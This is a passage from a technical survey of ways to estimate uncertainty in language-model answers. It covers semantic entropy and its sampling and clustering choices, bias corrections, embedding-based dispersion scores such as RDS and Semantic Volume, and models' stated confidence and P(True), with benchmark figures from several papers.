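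The researchers tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They checked all 150 claims by hand and found that 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. But after the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest. With only 45 false claims, all from one model, the test is too small to show which score is better.

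Most of the procedure's errors came from the second step, because some questions were not about the claim's main point. GPT-4 also refused to answer some questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set its uncertainty to the maximum. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the test, even before grouping them.

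### Choosing the temperature and the number of samples

If the sampling temperature is too low, the samples are nearly identical even when the model is unsure, and if it is too high, many of them make no sense. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5 on both question sets. At 1.5, many answers were meaningless strings of words from the passage, and the accuracy of the entailment model fell from over 92% to 61%.

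Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, excluded improbable tokens, and reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. An advantage of this temperature is that each cluster's share of the answers estimates how likely the model is to give that meaning. Some commercial models also accept no other setting.

The temperature has to stay the same once a system is in use, because changing it changes the scores. Suppose each of the three cities were a single token, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy would fall from 0.898 to 0.594.

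For the number of samples, Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 on CoQA and found no significant improvement beyond ten. OATML considers about five to be plenty. Two are often too few, as Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) show in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*. Their AUROC results for Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, include the probability of a single answer generated at low temperature:

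| Question set | Probability of one answer | Discrete semantic entropy, 2 samples | Discrete semantic entropy, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.695 | 0.647 | 0.762 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.698 | 0.618 | 0.719 |
| TriviaQA | 0.672 | 0.638 | 0.688 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.645 | 0.793 | 0.866 |

Sampling two answers did worse than using the probability of one answer on three of the four sets, while sampling five did better on all four. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so the score has two possible values and most questions are tied. Five samples allow seven combinations of cluster sizes, and ten allow 42.

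### Choosing how to group the answers

Exact matching is enough when answers have a fixed form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The software only has to remove differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. For free text, the main options are a small entailment model or a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether one answer entails the other.

McCabe and colleagues compared these options with a person's grouping of answers from GPT-4o-mini. Each of the 131 questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth", had more than one right answer. Where the person found several meanings among the answers, the entailment model matched the person's decision on 85% of answer pairs and the general-purpose model on 84%. Where the person put every answer in one cluster, the figures were 89% and 80%. Clustering by embeddings reached 82% where the person found several meanings,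 but fell to 66% when the cutoff for treating answers as equivalent was too loose. The researchers chose the entailment model because it was cheaper and about as accurate.

An entailment model usually needs the question as well as the answers. On its own, "Paris" does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", because it isn't a statement. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before comparing them. This matters less if the prompt already asks for complete sentences, and McCabe and colleagues left the question out.

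### What a grouping error does to the score

If the entailment model fails to match "It's Canberra" with "Canberra", the cluster sizes in the example change from 6, 3 and 1 to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The number of clusters rises from 3 to 4, the largest share falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the entropy rises from 0.898 to 1.280. The model now looks much more uncertain about the question, even though its answers haven't changed.

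Splitting a cluster raises the entropy by the cluster's share of the samples times the entropy of the split within it. Here the cluster has a share of 0.6 and splits 4 to 2, which has an entropy of 0.637, so the increase is 0.6 × 0.637 = 0.382. False splits therefore raise the entropy most in large clusters. If all ten samples agree and the software wrongly separates two of them from the other eight, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.500, and a system might withhold an answer that the model gave consistently.

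When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The strict rule put these in different clusters, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group the date with the year, but it also merges vague answers with specific ones, which may hide a real disagreement about the details.

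Wrong merges lower the entropy, which would fall to 0.673 if the software put "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in one cluster. OATML describes a system that treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" is right. The group recommends checking the clusters by hand on examples from the intended use.

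Even perfect grouping by meaning doesn't show whether answers vary because the model is uncertain or because the question has many right answers. One of McCabe and colleagues' questions asks for a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. A model that names a different one each time has high semantic entropy even though all its answers are correct.

### Choosing which answer to show

The samples measure uncertainty, but the user needs a single answer, so Farquhar and colleagues generate one more at a temperature of 0.1 and use it as the model's best guess. This answer is close to what the model would give without an uncertainty score, so adding the score doesn't change the system's accuracy. But the answer may belong to a small cluster. If it were "Sydney" in the example, its confidence score of 0.3 would be a better guide than the entropy, which would still be 0.898.

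The alternative is to show an answer from the largest cluster. This takes no extra generation, and the cluster's share of the samples is a confidence score for that answer. This rule changes which answers the system shows, so the system's accuracy has to be measured again.

### What it costs

Generating K answers instead of one adds the most compute. With a reasoning model, each sample also includes a full chain of reasoning. Grouping the answers needs at most K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, each with two entailment checks. Ten samples therefore need at most 45 comparisons and 90 checks, and twenty need at most 190 comparisons and 380 checks.

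The actual number is usually much lower, because the software compares each answer only with the first member of each cluster. In the example, it needs 12 comparisons if Canberra appears first, then Sydney, then Melbourne. Kuhn and colleagues report that a small entailment model makes a comparison in less time than the main model takes to generate one token. With a general-purpose model, each comparison is another request, which may take as much compute as a short answer. OATML estimates that the whole method takes around ten times the compute of a single answer. Some researchers have trained probes to predict semantic entropy without the extra samples, but these are no longer simple baselines.

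### Why ten samples underestimate the entropy

Ten samples often miss some of the answers a model might give. A meaning with a probability of 0.1 has a 35% chance of not appearing, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance. The discrete formula assigns zero probability to every unseen meaning, so its estimates are too low on average. If the true probabilities of the three cities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy would be 0.898, but the average estimate from ten samples would be 0.785.

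The weighted version has the same problem, because it rescales the probabilities of the observed clusters to sum to one. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whose coronation a march was written for. In one scenario, the sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8, and in the other, each probability is halved, for a total of 0.4. The rescaled shares are identical, so the weighted entropy is 1.07 nats in both scenarios, even though 60% of the model's probability in the second belongs to unsampled answers.

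McCabe and colleagues estimated the error by treating the weighted entropy of 100 samples as the true value. Discrete entropy from ten samples was too low on average. The error was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, some with more than one reference answer.

### What the corrections gain

The simplest correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses the number of clusters that contain a single sample. If many meanings have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The estimated probability of all the unseen meanings together, known as the missing mass, is

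missing mass = (clusters with one sample) / K

In the example, only "Melbourne" appears once, so the missing mass is 1/10. The Chao-Shen estimator then multiplies each observed share by 0.9 and gives extra weight to clusters that ten samples could easily have missed. This raises the entropy from 0.898 to 1.057. The estimate can be too high when a very rare meaning appears early.

McCabe and colleagues combined this correction with an estimate of the number of meanings based on graded similarity between answers. Their version had the lowest error for all five models on all four question sets. For Mistral 7B on BioASQ, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. Their version also detected wrong answers better than the uncorrected discrete and weighted entropies, ranking fourth or fifth among 11 scores, while those two ranked between seventh and eleventh.

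McCabe and Huang (2026) found in *SENECA* that a more accurate entropy estimate does not always lead to better decisions. Their method looks for the value of the missing mass that equals the probability ten samples would be expected to miss if that value were right. In simulations with more equally likely meanings than samples, this reduced the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49. On real answers from five models to six question sets, SENECA and four other corrected estimators all had a higher overall AUROC than the usual semantic entropy. But the five differed by less than 0.001 in AUROC, and an estimate of the number of meanings ranked first.

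This is probably because AUROC depends only on the order of the questions. The underestimate is largest for questions whose answers can have many different meanings, and most of these already rank as highly uncertain. Correcting their scores raises them further without changing the order much. A system that only decides whether to answer can therefore skip the correction.

Ciosek and colleagues' method gains more because it reduces the number of samples. It starts with a probability distribution over how the model's answers might divide among meanings, and updates it after each sample. If the answer "Canberra" alone has a probability of 0.5, based on its token probabilities, the method rules out any division that gives the cluster containing "Canberra" less than 0.5. It stops sampling once the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so easy questions use fewer samples than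 hard ones. On average, it needed 41% fewer samples than the *Nature* version to reach the same AUROC.

Most of the benefit comes when samples are scarce. Averaged over three models and four question sets, with the same number of samples for every question, the AUROC values were:

| Samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

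The method can give a useful score even from one sample, because if an answer has a probability near 1, any other meaning must be unlikely. But it needs token probabilities, as well as a separate set of questions (200 in these tests) for estimating how many meanings to expect.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues also use token probabilities, but they keep the unseen probability in the calculation. They assign it to "any possible answer" and spread it evenly over the observed meanings and the category of other answers. In the coronation example, their entropy is 1.27 when the unseen probability is 0.2 and 1.52 when it is 0.6. They tested ten models on four question sets with five samples per question, and their score beat each rival in a significant majority of the 40 comparisons. The margins were usually small. On TriviaQA, their score had an AUROC of 0.832 for Llama 2 7B and 0.804 for Falcon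 40B, compared with 0.817 and 0.786 for weighted semantic entropy.

The unseen probability also works as a score without any grouping. It did better than weighted semantic entropy for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions (0.782 to 0.755) but worse for Falcon 40B on TriviaQA (0.725 to 0.786). Both scores work only with short answers, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability and nearly all of the total probability would count as unseen.

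Another approach searches for the missing meanings instead of estimating their probability. Aichberger and colleagues' 2024 method for generating diverse answers finds the words that matter most to an answer's meaning, such as "Einstein" in a sentence about relativity, and replaces them with plausible alternatives. The model then continues the answer from the replaced word, and the calculation corrects for the deliberate substitution. This finds alternatives that ordinary sampling would reach only by chance, but it requires token probabilities and access to the internals of the entailment model.

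All of these corrections assume the clusters are correct, but a false split also creates clusters with a single sample, which the ecological correction wrongly counts as evidence of further unseen meanings. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) analyses the case where the comparisons are unreliable but their error rates are known. It proves that more answers are needed as the comparisons become less reliable, and that far fewer are enough when only a few meanings can be rare.

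## Measuring the spread of sampled answers by similarity

Clustering answers by meaning requires a yes-or-no decision about each pair, and some pairs don't fit either choice. Lin and colleagues give the example "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" differ in meaning but are related, because Olympia is in Greece. Clustering also assumes that if answer A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An entailment model's judgements don't always follow this rule, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers.

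The alternative is to score the similarity of each pair of sampled answers from 0 to 1, then combine the scores into one number. This number measures semantic dispersion, which is how far apart the answers are in meaning.

### Scoring each pair

Jaccard similarity treats each answer as a set of words. It divides the number of words the two answers share by the number of distinct words in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

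Jaccard similarity, the fraction of two answers' distinct words that appear in both, needs no model, but it ignores word order and negation, and filler words distort it. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" share three of their five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer but share only one of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.25.

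Lin and colleagues got better results with an entailment model, which gives a probability to each of three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction). The similarity of two answers is the probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. If "Olympia" entails "Greece" with a probability of 0.9, and "Greece" entails "Olympia" with a probability of 0.1, their similarity is 0.5.

They also tried one minus the probability of contradiction, which did worse, probably because answers can be nonsensical without contradicting each other. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". The contradiction-based score was low for this question, and the entailment-based score was high.

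### Reducing the table to one number

The simplest summary is the average distance between answers. For K answers with similarities w(i, j), it is

average distance = 1 − (1/K²) × Σ w(i, j)

where the sum includes each answer's similarity to itself. Lin and colleagues call this the degree measure, because in a network of answers the degree of an answer is its total similarity to all of them.

The ten answers about Australia's capital form clusters of 6, 3 and 1. If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the average distance is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. This is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, disagree. An answer's average similarity to all ten is a confidence score for that answer. Here it equals the cluster's share of the answers, which is 0.6 for "Canberra", 0.3 for "Sydney" and 0.1 for "Melbourne".

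A second summary estimates the number of meanings, but allows fractions. It uses a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where W is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of the answers' degrees. Each group of answers with no links to the rest gives L one eigenvalue of 0. The score adds up how far the eigenvalues λ fall below 1:

eigenvalue score = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

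With the all-or-nothing similarities, L has three eigenvalues of 0 and seven of 1, so the score is exactly 3, the number of clusters. When no eigenvalue is above 1, the score also equals the sum of 1/degree over all the answers, which is simpler to compute. Each of the six "Canberra" answers has a degree of 6 and contributes 1/6, so together they count as one meaning.

Graded similarities give values between those of the possible clusterings. Suppose a model answers the Zeus question with "Olympia" six times, "Greece" three times and "Corinth" once, and "Corinth" has no similarity to the others:

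| Similarity of "Olympia" and "Greece" | Average distance | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate clusters) | 0.54 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| 1 (one cluster) | 0.18 | 2 |

A clustering method has to choose between the top and bottom rows, whose average distances differ by a factor of three. In real examples from Lin and colleagues, the eigenvalue score was just over 2 for ten answers about which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in, and almost 6 for ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

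The third summary, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues to give each answer coordinates that place similar answers close together. An answer's confidence score is the negative of its distance from the centre, and the uncertainty score is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. With three eigenvectors, the 6-3-1 example has an eccentricity of √2, or 1.41. Each "Canberra" answer lies 0.26 from the centre, each "Sydney" answer 0.48 and the "Melbourne" answer 0.95.

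### The 2023 results

Lin and colleagues tested the three summaries on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and CoQA with four models (OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5). They sampled 20 answers per question and used GPT-3.5 to grade them. When LLaMA 13B answered only the half of the TriviaQA questions with the lowest average distance, its accuracy rose from 62% to about 90%.

The choice of similarity mattered more than the choice of summary. On TriviaQA with LLaMA, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 85.3% for the average distance, 85.0% for the eigenvalue score and 84.7% for eccentricity, all three using entailment similarity. It was 78.8% for the number of clusters and 79.2% for semantic entropy. The best possible value was 87.0%.

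The benefit of graded similarity was clearest on CoQA with GPT-3.5. Ranking answers by the number of clusters gave an area of 80.7%, barely above the 79.8% of a random order, while the graded scores reached about 89%. The prediction rejection ratios were about 0.05 for the cluster count and 0.5 for the graded scores. Both kinds of score used the same entailment model, so the cluster count did worse because it turned the model's probabilities into yes-or-no decisions and then used only the number of clusters.

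The lead over semantic entropy is less certain. Semantic entropy did better on TriviaQA with LLaMA 2, 94.0% to 93.1%. Its other results may be too low, because the comparison predates corrections to semantic entropy's formula and code.

### Spread in embedding space

Comparing ten answers with an entailment model can take 90 checks. An embedding model, or encoder, needs to process each answer only once. It turns the answer into a vector, which is scaled to length 1. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

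The average of the vectors is their centroid, ū. If all the vectors point the same way, the centroid also has a length of 1. If they point in different directions they partly cancel, and the centroid is shorter. Its length is therefore enough to measure the spread:

mean squared distance from the centroid = 1 − |ū|²

This follows from expanding the squared distance of a unit vector u from the centroid ū, which gives 1 − 2(u · ū) + |ū|². The average of u · ū over all the answers is |ū|², so the average squared distance is 1 − |ū|².

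The squared length |ū|² is also the average cosine over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. The mean squared distance therefore equals Lin and colleagues' average distance, with cosines as the similarities. If the vectors for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne were at right angles to each other, the centroid would be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), its squared length would be 0.46, and the score would again be 0.54.

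*Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) uses a closely related score. It fits a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere, to the embeddings. The standard estimate of the distribution's concentration depends only on the length of the centroid, so ranking questions by it would give the same order as ranking them by mean squared distance.

*No Dataset Needed for Downstream Knowledge Benchmarking* (Simione, 2024) was an early use of embedding spread to compare models rather than answers. Ten models each gave 100 one-word answers to an opinion question about a topic. In 74% of comparisons between two models, the one whose answers had less spread was at least as accurate on trivia questions about that topic.

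### The Radial Dispersion Score

*Distance Is All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) proposes the Radial Dispersion Score, or RDS. It measures the distance from the centroid by adding up the absolute differences in every coordinate, written ‖ ‖₁, instead of squaring them:

RDS = Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖₁

For the three cities at right angles, RDS is 10.8. Because RDS is a sum, it grows with the number of samples, so every question needs the same number of them. A weighted version, which needs token probabilities, multiplies each answer's distance by that answer's share of the sampled probability and moves the centroid towards the more probable answers.

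The argument for RDS is that it can still vary when the vectors cancel completely, whereas the mean squared distance is then always at its maximum of 1. But in that case the centroid is at zero, so RDS is just the sum of ‖uᵢ‖₁ over the answers. That sum depends on how each vector lies relative to the coordinate axes, not on how the answers differ from one another. Complete cancellation also requires the average cosine between different answers to be negative, which is unlikely for ten answers to one question. Even random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.11 with one common encoder and 0.52 with another, according to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026).

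Nguyen and colleagues tested RDS on four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used two sets of science questions (the very hard GPQA Diamond and the easier SciQ) and two sets of arithmetic problems. They sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and embedded them with MiniLM, a small encoder. An answer to a science question counted as right if its word overlap with the reference was high enough. Averaged over the four models, the AUROC values were:

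| Question set | RDS | Mean squared distance | Average distance (Lin) | Majority share | Average log-probability of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| SciQ | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| SVAMP | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

RDS had the highest overall average of these scores, at 0.789, and its weighted version reached 0.797. Semantic entropy averaged 0.697. But most of the lead over the majority share came from GPQA, where the sampled answers rarely matched exactly and the majority share was close to chance. RDS was hardly better there than the average log-probability of a single answer. On arithmetic, where answers match exactly, counting them worked about as well as embedding them.

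The paper's results contradict its claim that its scores beat all the baselines in every setting. In four of the 16 combinations of model and question set, a baseline did better than every version of RDS, and it was a different baseline each time. The unweighted version, the only one that can be computed without token probabilities, beat all nine baselines in nine combinations. Several of the weighted version's wins over the majority share were tiny, such as 0.850 to 0.849.

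The result depends on the number of samples too. The paper varied this number for one model, Falcon3 7B, and the AUROC values on SVAMP were:

| Samples | Weighted RDS | Majority share | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.923 |
| 20 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| 40 | 0.934 | 0.941 | 0.920 |

PRO is an earlier score by the same researchers that uses the probabilities of the most likely samples. Weighted RDS led only with 10 samples, the number used in the main comparison. Its lead on this set is probably noise, since a real advantage would be unlikely to appear with 10 samples but not with 5 or 20. RDS had a more consistent lead on GPQA, where it beat the other sampling-based scores with 10 and 20 samples, though not with 5.

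The experiment supports using the spread of embeddings, but gives little reason to prefer RDS to the simpler mean squared distance, which averaged 0.776.

### Semantic Volume

A different approach measures the volume that the vectors span. Two vectors span a parallelogram, three span a slanted box, and the idea extends to any number. If the vectors nearly coincide, the shape is almost flat and its volume is close to zero. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines its score as

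semantic volume = log det(VᵀV + εI)

where the columns of V are the embeddings and VᵀV is the table of their pairwise similarities. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², or 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 0.75 when c is 0.5. The constant ε is 10⁻¹⁰, and keeps the determinant above zero when two answers are identical. Before computing the volume, the method reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions, 20 in the test on answers, by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation.

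When answers are short, the tiny constant makes a new wording count nearly as much as a new answer. Each word-for-word repeat multiplies the determinant by about ε, which lowers its logarithm by about 23. Suppose answers naming different cities have a cosine of 0, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" have a cosine of 0.9, and the dimensions are not reduced. If the model writes "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once, the score is −158. Changing two of the "Canberra" answers to "It's Canberra" raises the score to −137, while changing them to a fourth city raises it to −135.

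Li and colleagues present the score as a generalisation of semantic entropy and prove that it tracks the entropy of the embeddings if they follow a Gaussian distribution. Short answers that repeat exactly don't fit that assumption. For them, the score is closer to a count of different wordings, which grouping by meaning was meant to avoid.

It still did well in the published test. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and used 5,000 questions from each of two sets, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the AUROC values were:

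| Score | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | 0.797 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.739 | 0.649 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.733 | 0.624 |
| Log-probability | 0.655 | 0.567 |

They also tested five larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and report that the score still outperformed the baselines. The baselines did not include any of Lin and colleagues' graded scores or the mean squared distance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the volume itself helped or whether any measure of embedding spread would have done as well.

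The same formula can be used to detect ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 variations of each question, and a large volume suggested that the question was ambiguous. This method was right for 58.0% of the questions in CLAMBER and 55.7% in AmbigQA, while the best competing methods reached 57.3% and 54.9%. All of these results are only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time on both datasets.

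### Audio and visual questions

A more independent test comes from researchers who used both scores as baselines for their own method. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) covers models that accept text, images, audio and video. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 each answered about 3,700 questions six times. The study changed both formulas slightly. Its RDS is the average straight-line distance from the centroid, and its Semantic Volume subtracts the centroid from every vector first. The AUROC values were:

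| Model and questions | Majority share | RDS | Semantic Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, audio | 0.451 | 0.665 | 0.667 |
| Gemini, visual | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.606 |
| Gemini, both, multiple choice | 0.563 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Gemini, both, open answer | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.592 |
| MiniCPM, audio | 0.724 | 0.712 | 0.717 |
| MiniCPM, visual | 0.676 | 0.596 | 0.609 |
| MiniCPM, both, multiple choice | 0.546 | 0.498 | 0.514 |
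| MiniCPM, both, open answer | 0.678 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

Ghinassi and colleagues call the two dispersion scores "considerably stronger than we anticipated" because of one row of the table, Gemini's results on audio questions. On these questions, its samples agreed slightly more often when the answer was wrong, so the majority share and semantic entropy both did worse than chance. The spread of the embeddings still separated right answers from wrong ones. Counting matching answers worked better in the other seven rows, including both sets of visual questions.

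On Gemini's audio questions, the distances contained information that the counts lacked, so the audio result wasn't just due to a coarse count performing badly. When the researchers compared only questions with the same majority share, RDS and Semantic Volume had AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.756. On the questions that combined sound and images, the same comparison gave AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.525 for both models, which is about chance.

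RDS and Semantic Volume never differed by more than 0.016 in the table, although their formulas look very different. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that how the similarities are summarised matters less than how similarity is measured. Ghinassi and colleagues recommend testing any such score on a small labelled sample of each type of input before relying on it.

### Negations, numbers and boilerplate

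All the embedding scores assume that answers with different meanings have embeddings that are far apart. But encoders learn mostly to recognise texts on similar subjects, and a right and a wrong answer to the same question are usually about the same subject, so their embeddings may be close together.

Negation is the best-known failure. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests encoders on a headline about a polar bear study that might help fight obesity. A good encoder should place a paraphrase closer to the headline than a negation of the headline, but most of the general-purpose encoders tested did not. The problem can be worse in long sentences, where a negation changes only a small part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) took a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars and changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". The two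 versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Encoders can also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with one candidate answer giving a stake of 20% and the other 5%. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM, the encoder in the RDS experiment, scored 50.6% with ordinary whole numbers.

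Yet RDS had an average AUROC of 0.88 on SVAMP, where every answer is a number. The two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues tested whether an encoder represents 20 as more than 15, while a dispersion score only requires "20" and "5" to have different vectors. Bare numbers probably do, but long sentences that differ by a single digit may not.

If every sample begins by restating the question, this shared boilerplate also makes the vectors more similar and reduces the spread, regardless of the answers, so it is better to embed only the short final answer. A quick way to check an encoder is to change a number or add a "not" in some real answers, and see whether the cosine similarity to the original is lower than for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

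### Paraphrases and uneven distances

Embeddings can also make answers look more different than they are. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that the average distance includes distances between different wordings of one answer, so it is above zero even if every sample means the same thing. It recommends grouping the answers by meaning first, then measuring the distances between groups.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) does this for computer programs. It groups programs that behave identically when run, and weights the distance d between each pair of groups by their shares p:

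semantic distance entropy = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The sum counts each pair of groups once. If all the distances are 1, the sum for the 6-3-1 example is 0.27, half of the 0.54 from Lin and colleagues' formula, which counts each pair in both directions. A second version uses only the distances from the group containing the program shown to the user, which gives 0.4 if that group is the largest. Both versions keep the graded distances and ignore differences in wording, but mistakes in the grouping affect them, as they do semantic entropy. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also uses clusters, but forms them from distances between embeddings, so it needs no entailment model.

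An encoder may also place different answers far apart on one subject and close together on another. If every pair of different answers to a question has the same cosine c, the mean squared distance is the all-or-nothing value times 1 − c. Suppose c is 0.7 for names of cities and 0.9 for years. A question about a city with clusters of 8, 1 and 1 has a score of 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.10, and a question about a year with clusters of 6, 3 and 1 has a score of 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.05. The score ranks the city as more uncertain, although the model is less consistent about the year. The majority share would rank the two questions correctly.

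Longer answers can produce the same kind of error. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150. With the encoder BGE, the average cosine similarity between different comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the texts got longer. With another encoder, MPNet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A model's long answers could therefore look more consistent than its short ones because of the encoder alone. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) traces most of this effect to changes of subject within a text rather than to length itself. An encoder typically averages over the whole text, and averages of many different things tend to resemble one another. An answer that covers several topics is therefore more likely to hide a disagreement than an equally long one that repeats a single point.

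## Asking the model how sure it is

A third way to get a score is to ask the model to assess its own answer. This takes one short extra request or a few extra words in the same reply, so it needs much less compute than sampling.

### Two ways to ask

One way is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true:

> Question: What is the capital of Australia?
> Proposed answer: Canberra
> Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false? Reply with the letter only.

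The software doesn't use the letter itself. It reads the probabilities of the two letters as the next token and computes

P(True) = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If "A" has a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.06, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this score in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks the question twice, swapping the order of the options, and averages the results so that a preference for one letter cancels out. P(True) requires token probabilities, but only for a single token, so it avoids the problems that length and filler words cause in scores for whole answers.

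The other way is to ask for a number:

> Answer the following question. Then give your confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means no confidence and 100 means absolute certainty.

This is close to the prompt used in *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026). A prompt can also ask for a verbal grade. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offered ten grades, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Stated confidence requires only the model's text output.

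*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in the same answer was usually higher when the conversation attributed it to the model rather than to the user. For some wrong answers, this change in attribution raised confidence from close to 0 to as high as 60%. This is a reason to ask for the assessment in a fresh conversation, as Moon did for P(True).

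### Early results

Kadavath and colleagues tested pre-trained models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. It improved with 20 examples in the prompt and, for short answers, when the model also saw some of the other answers it had sampled. The largest model's answers were much more likely to be right if their P(True) was above 0.5. Answers written by smaller models were easier to judge than those written by larger ones, whatever the size of the model judging them.

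The researchers also looked briefly at models trained further on human preferences, as chatbots are. These models' probabilities were far too extreme, but raising the temperature to 2.5 when computing them largely fixed this. With two options, this changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. In the later *Nature* experiments, P(True) did clearly worse than semantic entropy.

### Why stated numbers bunch together

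Dai and Wang asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of the questions and answered 85% of those correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% and answered 79% of those correctly.

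This is probably because a model writes its confidence as text, and round numbers are common in its training text. Greedy decoding makes this worse, because a model that gives "95" a probability of 0.5 on one question and 0.9 on another writes 95 both times. Dai and Wang found further evidence by changing the scale. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models still gave values near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and they still preferred round numbers on scales with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model.

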